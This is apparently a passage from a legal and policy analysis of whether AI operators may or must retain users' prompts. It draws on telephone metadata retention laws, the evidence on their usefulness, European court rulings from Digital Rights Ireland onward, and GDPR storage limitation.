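The clearest evidence that AI retention changes behaviour comes from organisations. After Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles they should not have seen before, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. If such questions leak or get into training data, a high score may show only that a model has memorised the answers.

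Anthropic could answer that it stores conversations to catch misuse and not to train on them. The foundation would have to take its word for this, and one mistake could spoil a test that took a great deal of work to write. The refusal also left the public without an independent measurement of one of the strongest models available. But the refusals are poor evidence of how ordinary users behave, because a foundation or a bank has staff who read retention terms, unlike most people who use a chatbot at home.

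### Whether unread text does any harm

Suppose the host keeps the woman's letter about her father for 30 days, then deletes it without anyone having opened it. Her life is the same as if the host had kept nothing. If harm means making someone worse off, it is hard to see how the host harmed her.

Operators can also do a lot to keep stored text from being read. OpenAI secured the chats it had to preserve and let only a small, audited legal and security team access them. Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation. Someone who trusts these controls could reasonably consider the stored text secure and unlikely to be read.

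One reply is that exposing people to a risk can be wrong even when nothing happens. Parents may fairly resent a driver who speeds past their children's school, even if he hits nobody. An operator also cannot promise that stored text will stay unread. The 20 million OpenAI conversations came from compressed files that the company could not search, but they became readable because of a lawsuit. Anyone who found the right address could read prompts on DeepSeek's servers with a single browser query.

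Another reply is that stored prompts give power over users to whoever can search them. In *Chatrie*, the Court saw the danger in the ability to pick any two hours out of a complete record, with the benefit of hindsight. A company with everyone's prompts has a similar ability, and so does anyone who can force the company to use it. Users may sensibly be wary of criticising such a company or its government, even if nobody has opened their files. But the Court found that a search took place when the police acquired the data, not when Google stored it, so its reasoning supports strict rules on access more directly than a ban on storage. The European Union's highest court has gone further and treated compulsory storage as an interference with privacy in itself.

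The third reply is that storage can take away people's control over their own words. Someone who photocopies a friend's diary has wronged the friend even if they never read the copy. This argument is strongest when the operator promised not to keep the text or the user asked for its deletion, as in the months when OpenAI had to keep deleted chats. It is weaker when the customer knowingly accepted a 30-day retention window and had a real alternative.

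The argument from risk is the most useful of the three for deciding what an operator should keep, because it does not depend on whether storage is itself an injury. It also leads to practical measures, since an operator can reduce the risk by storing less text, deleting it sooner or encrypting it with keys it does not hold. Limiting staff access helps against a curious employee or a thief with an employee's password, but much less against a court order, because the staff who carry out the order are authorised to open the files.

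## Telephone metadata retention laws and the evidence of their usefulness

Governments have long required telephone companies, and later internet providers, to keep metadata about their customers' communications but not the content, whether or not anyone suspected those customers of a crime. Evidence that these records helped solve crimes would give some support to a similar rule for AI operators, provided that AI usage records are useful for the same reasons.

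### Why states wanted the records but not the words

Telephone companies used to keep a record of each call because they charged by the call, and police came to rely on those records. When the companies began to sell flat-rate and prepaid plans, many records lost their business purpose. European law generally required companies to delete or anonymise such data once they no longer needed it for billing. The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) gives this loss of records as one reason for a common European duty to retain data. The bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 made such a duty more urgent. The duty also had a commercial reason, since some countries already made companies buy storage equipment and others did not.

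Telephone companies did not normally record conversations, so a law requiring them to keep content would have meant recording everyone's calls. Governments also treat content as much more private than call records. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' annual report on police surveillance, *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 and Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997* (2026), describes secret access to content as "highly intrusive". Australian police need a warrant for it except in a few situations, such as a life-threatening emergency, but they can usually obtain call records with an authorisation from their own agency. The department adds that these records often provide the first leads in a case and can clear a suspect before police use more intrusive methods.

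### Four retention laws

The American rule, 47 CFR 42.6, is the narrowest. It covers only toll calls, which a company bills individually, so calls under a flat-rate plan may fall outside it. For 18 months, the company must keep the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call (FindLaw, *Retention of telephone toll records*, 2025). EPIC (2019), an American privacy group, argued for repeal because it considered the rule ineffective and the stored records an unnecessary security risk.

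The European Union's *Directive 2006/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) went much further, and justified itself by calling retention a "necessary and effective investigative tool". It covered fixed and mobile telephones, internet access, email and internet telephony. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the records that companies had to keep:

- the source and destination of a communication;
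- its date, time, duration and type;
- the equipment used, and the location of mobile equipment.

The EU's Data Retention Directive required companies to keep telephone metadata for between six months and two years. A European Parliament summary states that they could not retain anything under it that revealed the content of communications. Most countries chose one year, though Cyprus chose six months and Poland two years. The Directive allowed access to the data only "in specific cases" and left the procedures to each country. Its stated purpose was to fight serious crime, which each country could define for itself. Eight countries' laws went further, covering all criminal offences or general grounds such as public security. The EU's highest court annulled the Directive in 2014.

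Australia's 2015 law requires telephone companies and internet providers to keep a defined set of records for two years, according to the *Review of the mandatory data retention regime*. The required records exclude content. The law was expensive to introduce, and ARN, a trade publication, reported that the government gave 180 internet providers A$128.4 million.

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a company must keep records only if a minister orders it to and an independent judicial commissioner approves the order. The order can require the company to keep records for up to 12 months. These can include internet connection records, which show what online service a device contacted but not what the user did there.

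### How often investigators ask, and how far back

Police used the European records heavily. The European Commission counted about 2.6 million requests a year in 19 countries, or roughly 11 for every 100 recorded crimes. Poland alone reported more than a million in 2009. These counts overstate the number of investigations, because police in some countries had to send the same request to each of the main mobile companies.

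Nine countries also reported how old the records were when police first asked for them. These are the figures for 2008, and more than half of the requests were British:

| Age of record | Fixed telephone | Mobile telephone | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3–6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6–12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over a year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

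The finding that 86% of requests were for records less than six months old is weaker evidence for a short retention window than it seems, because police can't usefully ask for records that no longer exist. Of the nine countries, only Ireland and Latvia required companies to keep any records for more than a year. In Poland, which was not one of the nine, companies had to keep records for two years, and 9.5% of requests in 2009, or nearly 100,000, were for records over a year old.

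Counting requests also gives each one equal weight. European governments told the Commission that old records could be crucial in complex cases, such as organised crime or financial fraud, which may take months to discover. Police tended to request internet records later in an investigation, often after getting a name from a telephone record. Internet records are the most similar to AI usage records, and a quarter of the requests for them were for records more than six months old.

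Australia's figures are newer but have the same weakness. Agencies authorised access to existing telephone and internet records about 334,000 times in 2015–16 and 364,868 times in 2024–25. For wiretaps and other interception, the department's headline statistics include outcomes as well as warrants. In 2024–25 there were 2,726 warrants, and agencies used intercepted information in 2,156 arrests and 1,004 convictions. For telephone and internet records, the statistics include only the number of authorisations and the offences involved. Police clearly find these records worth requesting, but the statistics don't show how often a record made a difference.

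### The Commission's case for retention

The European Commission concluded in 2011 that retention was a valuable tool, relying mainly on what governments had told it. Finland rated 56% of 3,405 requests as important or essential to a case. The Netherlands counted 24 court judgments in seven months in which past traffic data had been decisive. Belgium described the kidnapping of an employee of Antwerp's criminal court. Location records linked the kidnappers' activities in three towns and helped convince the jury. In Germany, a man killed a police officer, fled in the officer's vehicle and abandoned it. There were no witnesses or forensic traces to identify him, but he had phoned someone to find another way to escape, and investigators had to start from the record of that call.

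These examples are good evidence that call records can matter a great deal in an investigation, but much weaker evidence for a legal duty to retain them, because companies would have kept some of the same records anyway. The Commission's statistics do not separate those records from the ones kept only because the law required it. Only ten governments replied to the request for cases, and they chose which ones to send. The Commission admitted that the evidence was limited "in some respects".

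### A rough test in Germany

The ideal way to measure what a retention law adds is to compare similar places with and without one. A roughly similar comparison is possible in Germany over time. Companies there were storing records under a retention law in 2008, and in March 2010 the constitutional court struck the law down and ordered them to delete those records.

Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues (2011), in *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, looked for signs that police had become less successful. They did the study at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law for the German justice ministry's Federal Office of Justice. Their main measure was the clear-up rate, the share of recorded crimes for which police identify a suspect. They compared it for individual offences between 1987 and 2010, and made some comparisons with Austria and Switzerland.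 They also interviewed 77 police officers, 26 prosecutors, five judges and six people from the telecommunications industry.

The researchers could not link any change in clear-up rates to the start or end of Germany's retention law. Switzerland had required retention for about ten years, but its clear-up rates were not systematically higher than Germany's. The researchers also checked killings from a list of cases that the federal police had compiled to show the harm done by missing records. Of five killings committed in Germany, three had led to a conviction within a year. In a fourth, investigators had access to retained records from the start but still had not solved the case.

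This makes it unlikely that retention had a large effect on crime overall, but the test could not have detected a small one. Suppose police solve 60,000 of 100,000 frauds in a year. If retained records helped them solve another 500, that would matter to the victims, but the rate would rise only from 60% to 60.5%, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. Albrecht (2012) acknowledged in *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* that only a drastic fall in the rates would have been visible.

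The test was weakest for computer crime, where retained records should help most. While the German law was in force, a temporary court order almost completely blocked police from using the retained records for these offences, so the study compared a period when police had hardly any access with one when they had none.

The study was also politically controversial. After an article in Der Spiegel gave the impression that the institute had written the report to order, the institute denied this in a press release, *Empirische Studie des Max-Planck-Instituts für ausländisches und internationales Strafrecht* (Max Planck Institute, 2012).

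### What the police answer

The investigators whom Albrecht and colleagues interviewed disagreed with the statistical findings. Officers from every field considered past records indispensable and said the largest gap was on the internet. Police often had the network address linked to a crime but could not find out whose it was, because providers deleted the information within days or refused to look it up.

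Police in Germany, Austria and Sweden also rejected the main alternative, "quick freeze", which works much like the American preservation requests described earlier. It comes too late for records that have already been deleted, and it requires a suspect, which police often don't have until they have seen the records.

These officers know from experience how investigations fail, which national statistics don't record. But their agencies chose them for the interviews, and they had an interest in keeping a useful power. In at least two cases they described, they could not avert a danger to someone's life because a company refused to hand over location or other data. A longer retention period would not have helped if the company already had the data.

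Both sides can be right, since records may be decisive in a few hundred serious cases without noticeably changing the overall clear-up rate. Albrecht and colleagues accept that this is possible. The dispute is then whether those cases justify keeping records on everyone, which cannot be decided from clear-up rates.

Investigators also said in the interviews that, before the court's decision, they had often used call records to decide whose phone to tap. They reported tapping phones more often without the records, though nobody measured the increase. A ban on keeping metadata may therefore lead to more surveillance of content.

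### The American bulk programme

In a more extreme arrangement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies and kept them for five years to search for terrorists' contacts. A secret court approved the collection from 2006 onward.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in 2014. Its members received classified briefings, so they had much better access to individual cases than the German researchers did. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The Board also concluded that the law did not authorise the programme.

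Two of the five members dissented. One, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the focus on thwarted attacks was too narrow, because the records also helped investigators set priorities and rule out leads. The majority accepted that the records could show that a foreign plot had no American connection, but doubted that the public should accept the collection of everyone's call records for cases in which the country was not in danger.

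This is strong evidence against a central government copy of everyone's records, at least for preventing terrorism, but much weaker evidence against retention by the companies themselves. In 2013, a separate review group appointed by the president found that investigators could readily have obtained the useful information with ordinary orders to the telephone companies, but those orders work only if the companies still have the records.

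### A call to a person and a request to a machine

In most of the successes police describe, the record connected a suspect with another person or a place. The German killer's call led police from an abandoned vehicle to the person who answered the phone. The Australian department says one use of such records is to prove that people "contacted each other at a critical point in time". In a conspiracy case, that contact may be a large part of the evidence, even if nobody knows what the conspirators said.

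An AI usage record rarely provides this kind of evidence, because the other party is always a model. Suppose the killer had asked a chatbot how to leave town. The operator's usage metadata might show that his account sent 40 tokens to a general model at 11:10 p.m. and received 300 back. Investigators would learn that someone had used the account at that time, and perhaps roughly where, but not that he was trying to leave town. The record also would not lead them to an accomplice.

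AI usage records are still useful for identifying people. If police find an operator's key in malware, the operator can look up the key's account and when it was used. This is similar to the address lookups that German investigators sorely lacked. Payment and timing records can also link accounts, as in the distillation campaigns described earlier. But if police have only a fraudulent letter that they think a model wrote, usage metadata contains nothing to match it with. The operator would have to search stored outputs, or hashes of them if the letter is an exact copy.

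Some AI usage metadata may also be available from other sources. A British internet connection record could already show that a device contacted a particular AI service, and when. The operator's log would add the account, the model and the token counts, which are useful for billing and abuse checks but reveal little about a crime.

If lawmakers copied the telephone rule for AI, users would also have less protection than callers had. Callers' words were fairly safe because telephone companies had no recordings of them. Many AI operators already store prompts by choice or under a contract, and a duty to keep usage metadata would not require them to delete any. The European Directive's exclusion of content applied only to what companies kept under the Directive. To give prompts similar protection, lawmakers would also have to restrict content retention.

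They would also have to define metadata carefully, because even internet providers sometimes retained more than the Directive covered. European data protection authorities found that some had kept full web addresses, email headers and lists of people copied into emails. AI operators have more fields that could be classed as either metadata or content, such as tool names and summaries.

German investigators used call records to choose whom to monitor more closely. An AI operator often could not use a general assistant's usage records this way, because they usually reveal less than a phone bill and so are a poor guide to which conversations are worth reading. If lawmakers required only usage metadata from AI operators, investigators would probably soon ask for the prompts too.

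## Digital Rights Ireland and whether its reasoning reaches AI requests

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, annulled the 2006 Data Retention Directive. The case concerned telephone and internet metadata, as did most of the rulings that followed it. The Court has never ruled on a duty to store AI prompts, so these cases are the best guide to whether a European state could impose one.

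### The 2014 judgment

Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the retention rules in Dublin, and the government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 people challenged them in Austria. Both national courts asked the Court of Justice whether the Directive was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. A law may limit these rights only if it respects their essence, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

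The Court held that the duty to store the data was itself an interference with privacy, and that police access was a further one. It did not matter whether the information was sensitive or whether anyone had been inconvenienced. On this view, a law that made a host keep the letter about the father with Parkinson's disease would interfere with the family's privacy even if the host later deleted the letter unread.

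The Court considered the interference particularly serious. Taken together, the records could reveal people's habits, homes, movements and relationships, and people might feel they were under constant surveillance. The Court also thought retention might change how people used phones and the internet, but it did not need to decide whether this violated freedom of expression.

The Directive passed the next two tests because fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and the records were a "valuable tool" for it. Opponents had objected that criminals could use anonymous services or ones the Directive did not cover. The Court replied that this made retention less useful but not unsuitable. It would probably say the same about the objection that attackers can switch to downloadable AI models.

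The Court did not ask for statistics on how much retention helped. Neither did the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, in a 2024 case from Slovenia. It had "no doubt" that phone records could be of considerable importance, while admitting that no empirical data had demonstrated this. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes that passage and describes a newer study of 11 EU countries. The study found that crime fell at least a year after retention began, apparently because people felt watched and not because police caught more offenders. If that is right, much of the benefit came from the same feeling of surveillance that the Court counted as a harm in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

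The Directive failed because it went further than strictly necessary. It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with not even a remote connection to crime, and made no exception for people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. It did not limit retention to data from a particular period or place, or about a group of people likely to be involved in serious crime.

The Court also objected that the Directive did not define serious crime, did not require a court or independent body to approve police access, and set retention periods without considering how useful each kind of record was. It also criticized the Directive for letting companies weigh cost when deciding how to secure the data, and for not requiring them to keep the data in the EU or destroy it irreversibly when the retention period ended.

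The Court listed these faults together and did not say which would have been enough on its own to invalidate the directive. Governments could therefore still argue that better rules on access and security would allow them to keep everyone's metadata.

### Content and the essence of privacy

Before it tested proportionality, the Court asked whether the Directive damaged the essence of the right to privacy. A government can justify a serious interference with a right if its reasons are strong enough, but no reason can justify violating the right's essence. *Making the essence of fundamental rights real*, a commentary on a later case, calls the essence an "inviolable core".

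In paragraph 39, the Court held that the Directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications. That reason would not apply to a law that required operators to store prompts.

The Court found a violation of the essence of privacy the following year, in *Schrems I* (2015). Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner, had objected to Facebook sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies might read it. In paragraph 94, the Court held that a law compromises this essence if it gives public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications.

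A duty to store prompts may not always violate the essence. *Schrems I* concerned access by the state. If an operator stored the prompts itself and released them only when a judge approved a request about a named suspect, the authorities would not have generalised access. A government could argue that such a law fell between the two cases, because it required operators to store content but gave the authorities no general right to read it. Opponents could reply that the 2014 judgment found no violation of the essence only because the Directive excluded content. Legal scholars have criticised the Court's reasoning about essence as hard to follow, so its answer is difficult to predict. The Court might not need to decide the question, because the law could fail on proportionality first.

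In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights examined a Russian law that required messaging services to keep everyone's messages for six months and metadata for a year. It found that the law violated the right to private life and impaired the very essence of that right. But Russia's security services had direct access to the stored messages without adequate safeguards, and the law also required services to help decrypt them. The judgment is strong authority against a similar law for AI, though it does not settle whether a law with strict limits on access would also violate the right.

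### What a state may require companies to keep

In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British laws, the Court rejected the main argument that remained after its 2014 ruling. It held that a country may not require general retention of traffic data (records such as who contacted whom and when) and location data to fight crime, even serious crime, but may require targeted retention. According to eucrim, a European criminal law journal, national courts then asked whether these rulings deprived countries of a tool they considered necessary.

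The Court answered in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) with a graded scheme, which it revised in 2024:

| Records | When a state may require companies to keep them for everyone | When only targeted retention is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names and contact details | To fight any crime | – |
| Internet addresses at the source of a connection | To fight serious crime, or any crime if strict separation prevents revealing combinations | – |
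| Other traffic data, and location data | Only during a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | To fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security |

Even in a national security emergency, a country may retain only what is strictly necessary, and only for as long as strictly necessary, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal*. The scheme does not provide for general retention of content on any ground.

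Governments tried to widen the exceptions. An adviser's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) acknowledged that the court's case law had worried some countries. But in an Irish case arising from a murder conviction, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) refused to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security.

Germany tried a shorter period, requiring companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten. The law excluded email and some telephone helplines, but not lawyers, doctors or journalists. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court still found this to be general retention, because a few weeks of records can reveal a great deal about someone's life.

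The 2024 ruling, by contrast, allowed countries to require general retention of internet addresses to combat criminal offences, in a case that arose from French efforts to identify people who shared copyrighted files, according to Agence Europe's *Court specifies certain requirements relating to storage methods and conditions of access*. Companies must keep the addresses in "watertight" separation from other data, so that nobody can combine them to build a picture of a person's private life. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some lawyers consider the ruling a reversal and others a narrow exception limited to its facts.

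Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, wants to extend this approach to all traffic and location data. He gave his opinion in September 2026 in a case about a Belgian law against fraud, malicious use of networks and breaches of network security. An AI operator's search for misuse is much closer to these purposes than to ordinary police work. Szpunar would allow general retention for these purposes under strict conditions, including genuinely watertight separation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He still thinks much of the Belgian law should fail, partly because it does not require such separation. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were only beginning their deliberations.

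Separation could work for AI usage metadata. An operator could keep account names in one store and the times and addresses of requests in another, and require a legal order to join them. Separation would do little to protect prompts, because a single prompt can contain a name, an illness and an employer. Even a favourable judgment in the Belgian case would therefore do little to help a government that wanted operators to keep content.

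### The 2020 ruling on hosting companies

Most of these cases rest on the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It applies mainly to services that carry signals or messages between people. A chatbot arguably does neither, because the user is writing to a machine, so a government might argue that the retention cases are irrelevant to AI.

*La Quadrature du Net* largely answers that argument. The French rules covered hosting companies, which store material for their customers, as well as telephone companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that some of these services were not communications services but reached nearly the same result through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 23(1) of the GDPR lets countries restrict people's data rights for purposes such as public security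 if the restriction respects the essence of those rights and is necessary and proportionate. The Court held that this article, read with the Charter, bars national laws that require hosting companies to retain personal data generally and indiscriminately.

This is probably the most important part of the case law for AI operators, because a company that runs models for the public handles personal data whether or not it is a communications service. Any national law that made it store prompts would have to satisfy the same conditions. SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* summarises the Court's objection to preventive retention, which is that the people whose data a company must keep have done nothing that links them to the purpose of the law. That objection also fits AI requests.

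The comparison has some limits. The French duty covered records that could identify people who had posted material online, not the private text of everything they wrote. An AI operator that deletes each prompt immediately is also not a typical host, though a retention law would make it store its customers' text. The GDPR protects information about people, so it would not by itself protect a company's source code or an unpublished chip design containing no personal data.

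### Retention proposals in 2026

The EU has had no common retention law since 2014, and the European Commission is considering a new one. The Commission had planned to finish assessing the options in early 2026 and suggested that a proposal might follow by the end of June. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that in July the assessment was still unpublished and the proposal looked less certain because at least one influential country had reservations.

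A new EU law could reach further than the old one. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* describes a paper from EU governments that lists hosting companies, cloud storage and messaging apps among the services the law might cover. Categories this broad could include companies that host AI models. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that the EU's data protection authorities warned against imposing retention on all current and future companies that handle data, because this could amount to mass surveillance. Microsoft argued for a duty limited to basic customer information and traffic data that companies already hold, with possible exemptions for services sold to businesses. The Commission is looking at metadata, and neither briefing mentions a plan to make AI operators keep prompts.

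Germany's plan is more advanced. On 22 April 2026, its cabinet adopted a bill to make telecommunications providers retain internet addresses, with separate preservation orders for other records, according to Gleiss Lutz's *German Government's draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings*. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, welcomed the bill in June. The government's text, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), gives examples of crimes that leave digital traces, such as the distribution of child abuse images and online shops selling nonexistent goods. In October, experts at a parliamentary hearing disagreed sharply about the plan, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill was still before the Bundestag, the lower house, in mid-November.

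Retention laws that German governments introduced in 2007 and 2015 both failed in the courts. heise online's *Cabinet initiates new data retention* reports that the government hopes its new bill will fare better because it is narrower. The government may be right, since the 2024 ruling makes internet addresses the easiest kind of traffic record to retain legally.

The bill's weakest point may be its three-month period. The federal police analysed about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse and calculated that they could have traced about 85% to a connection with 14 days of retention, and about 90% with 26 days. *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by the Piratenpartei, which opposes all such retention, reports these figures but acknowledges that the police and government do not think they apply readily to other crimes. A government that wanted AI prompts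 retained for 30 days or a year would need similar figures for AI misuse, and nobody has published any.

### From metadata to prompts

The argument against a general duty to store prompts starts from the rule that a state may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. The reason for the rule is that those records allow precise conclusions about the lives of people whom nobody suspects. Prompts allow conclusions at least as precise, so on this argument a state may not make operators keep everyone's prompts for that purpose either.

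People often tell a chatbot directly what an investigator would have to work out from phone records, as the woman with the letter-writing app did when she named her father's illness. A government could still dispute the claim about prompts, because a year of phone locations shows where someone sleeps and whom they visit, while a year of requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas would not. The argument still works if content is only as sensitive as traffic and location data, so it is consistent with the Court's observation in *Tele2* that such data can be no less sensitive than content. A government might quote that observation to deny that storing content is worse.

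The argument is much weaker against a duty to keep only usage metadata, which for a general assistant usually reveals less than a phone bill. A list of account names, times and token counts looks more like the customer details and internet addresses that states may require companies to keep for everyone. A year of times and network addresses could still reveal someone's movements, but a careful metadata duty for AI operators might survive a court challenge even though the telephone duty did not.

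### A company's own policy is not a state mandate

Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models for 30 days under its own policy. *Digital Rights Ireland* concerned data that companies had to store so that the authorities could access it. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. The judgment therefore does not make Anthropic's policy unlawful, although the policy must still comply with the GDPR.

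Lawmakers can blur the difference by permitting retention without requiring it. The Belgian law lets companies decide in some circumstances which data they need to keep, and lets them extend the retention period. Szpunar counted this discretion against the law because people could not tell from its text what companies would store. A law that authorised AI operators to keep whatever they considered necessary for safety might have the same problem.

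A private safety measure can also need legal permission. Messaging companies relied on a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive to scan private messages for child abuse material, and the Commission proposed in December 2025 to extend that exception, according to Digital Policy Alert. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the extension went through. An AI operator probably needs no such exception to scan requests to its own chatbot, but it might need one if its model read messages between two people inside a messaging app.

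### The operator as a party to the exchange

An AI operator receives a user's words and produces the answer, so it is more like the recipient of a letter than a telephone company, which carries words between other people. The ePrivacy Directive, where it applies, forbids "persons other than users" from storing or surveilling communications without consent. That prohibition seems to fit an AI operator poorly, because someone who receives a message is not eavesdropping on it.

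This is a fair reason to let operators keep prompts if their customers have agreed, but a weaker one for letting the state compel operators to keep them. A person who writes to a friend accepts that the friend may keep the letter, but not that a law may make every recipient in the country file letters for the police. The comparison also doesn't fit a company that hosts another firm's app, since the host may have no relationship with the person who typed the prompt.

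Banking rules provide better support for a duty imposed by the state. European governments already require banks to keep records of every customer's identity and transactions for years, whether or not they suspect the customer, and a bank is a party to those transactions. The courts have not treated this as general surveillance of the kind they condemned in 2014. But a bank's payment records are fairly limited. They may show that a customer paid a divorce lawyer, but they don't usually include details of the marriage. The banking rules are therefore a good precedent for keeping account and payment records at an AI company, but a poor one for keeping conversations.

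### Whether a list of models can be a target

A government could limit a retention duty to the most capable models and argue that the duty is targeted. The Court has not confined targeting to named suspects. It allows a country to keep records on everyone who passes through places with a high rate of serious crime, or sites such as airports and railway stations, even though nearly all of those people are innocent. If retention can target an airport because an attack there is unusually likely or damaging, perhaps it can also target a model that can help to design a pathogen.

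The comparison is good for a model that a few thousand approved biologists use, but not for one that hundreds of millions of people use to write emails, because a list of popular models could cover most of the public. Mildebrath and González Vidal quote the campaign group European Digital Rights, which considers the targeted retention laws in Belgium and Denmark to be general retention "in disguise". The regulator would also have to remove old models from the list, because if it only added new ones, the duty would eventually cover nearly all AI use.

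Data retention targeted at airports also covers only traffic and location data. Even if a court accepted that retention could target an AI model in the same way, it would still have to decide whether a state could require the operator to keep every word people typed into the model.

### Twelve months of prompts from all users

Suppose a country required every AI operator to store all prompts and outputs for 12 months. Police could read them only to investigate listed serious crimes and only with a judge's approval. Operators would have to encrypt the text, keep it in the EU and destroy it after the 12 months. Such a law would address nearly all of the 2014 judgment's criticisms of access and security.

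The law would almost certainly fail anyway. It covers everyone who uses AI without requiring any link to a crime, and the Court has rejected retention this broad for metadata since *Tele2*. Operators would have to keep a defendant's questions about their own trial, and an exemption for lawyers would not cover questions the defendant typed from a personal account. The 12-month period applies to every request, whether it concerns cooking or explosives, much as the Directive set its periods without regard to how useful the data was.

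Strict rules on access would not make up for this. Some experts advising the Commission suggested that governments should target access instead of retention. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal specialists, replied that this contradicts the Court's case law, which requires a separate justification for storage.

The government could try to rely on national security, but that would be hard to reconcile with a permanent duty, since the threat must be genuine and present or foreseeable and the retention must end when it is no longer strictly necessary. Yet according to one scholar whom Mildebrath and González Vidal cite, French prosecutors have affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994, and France's highest courts have accepted the approach. But France uses this argument for metadata, and a government that applied it to prompts would also have to overcome the objection from *Schrems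 I* and *Podchasov*.

### Thirty days for designated models

Suppose instead that a regulator tested models and designated those that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Operators would have to keep prompts and outputs from those models for 30 days and run automated checks on them. A reviewer could open a conversation only if a check had flagged it, and the police would need a judge's approval.

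Shortening retention to thirty days would help less than it seems, because the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for only four weeks. A time limit does not restrict whose data is kept. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some national authorities considered their laws targeted because of such limits, but these do not meet the Court's standard.

The law's purpose matters more. If the government justified the law as a way to catch fraudsters and hackers, it would count as a crime-fighting measure and would probably fail unless the designated models had a small and unusual group of users. Preventing a biological attack comes within the Court's idea of national security, because such an attack could threaten the population as a whole. The government would still have to show that the threat was real and not merely imaginable, and review the retention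 duty regularly. Test results showing that a particular model gives dangerous help would be much better evidence than a general fear of AI.

The automated checks would raise a separate problem. In 2020, the Court allowed states to order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only for national security, for a limited time and with effective review. The criteria must be specific, reliable and set in advance, which rules out self-learning systems. An AI classifier might meet this condition if it stayed fixed after its developers trained and tested it, but probably not if it changed its criteria as it read new prompts. A person must also check every positive result. The reviewers in this invented law could do this, but in the earlier example of one million accounts they would have about 101,000 flags to check each month.

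A court would also ask whether something less intrusive would work nearly as well. The operator could screen requests live, count flags for each account and keep the text of flagged requests only. Each stored conversation would have at least some connection to the danger, which the Directive did not require. To defend the wider duty, the government would need evidence of attacks that these measures missed but stored, unflagged text revealed. The attacks that Anthropic caught only by looking across many requests involved stolen keys, not biological weapons, and its reports do not show whether counting flags would have found them.

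## Storage limitation under the GDPR

An operator that chooses to keep prompts must still comply with the GDPR if it offers its service to people in the EU, even if it is an American company. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (European Parliament and Council, 2016) does not set a maximum number of days for storing a prompt, so the operator must set a period based on its purpose for keeping the prompts and be able to defend that period.

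### How a purpose sets a period

Article 5(1)(c) (data minimisation) allows a company to hold only the personal data that its purpose requires. Article 5(1)(e) (storage limitation) allows it to keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Under Article 5(2), the company must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so an operator that keeps prompts for 30 days must be able to show a regulator why ten days would be too few.

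An operator must decide on its purpose for the data by the time it collects it, and state that purpose clearly. "Safety" is probably too vague, because it does not indicate how long the data should be kept. A live filter needs a prompt for a few seconds, while someone tracing a stolen key may need several weeks of prompts. An operator that wants to do both should probably set a separate retention period for each purpose.

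### A copy that Digi forgot to delete

Digi is one of Hungary's main internet and television providers. After a server fault in April 2018, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but left the copy in place. In September 2019, an ethical hacker accessed Digi's data on about 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian regulator found that Digi had stored the copy for nearly 18 months for no purpose, and fined it 100 million forints, or about €248,000.

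Digi challenged the decision, and the case reached the Court as *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2022). The Court thought making the copy could be lawful, because customers need a working subscriber database to get the service they pay for and would expect the company to test and repair it. But Digi could not keep the copy after it had finished the tests. Digi argued that it had overlooked the database, and the Court called this irrelevant.

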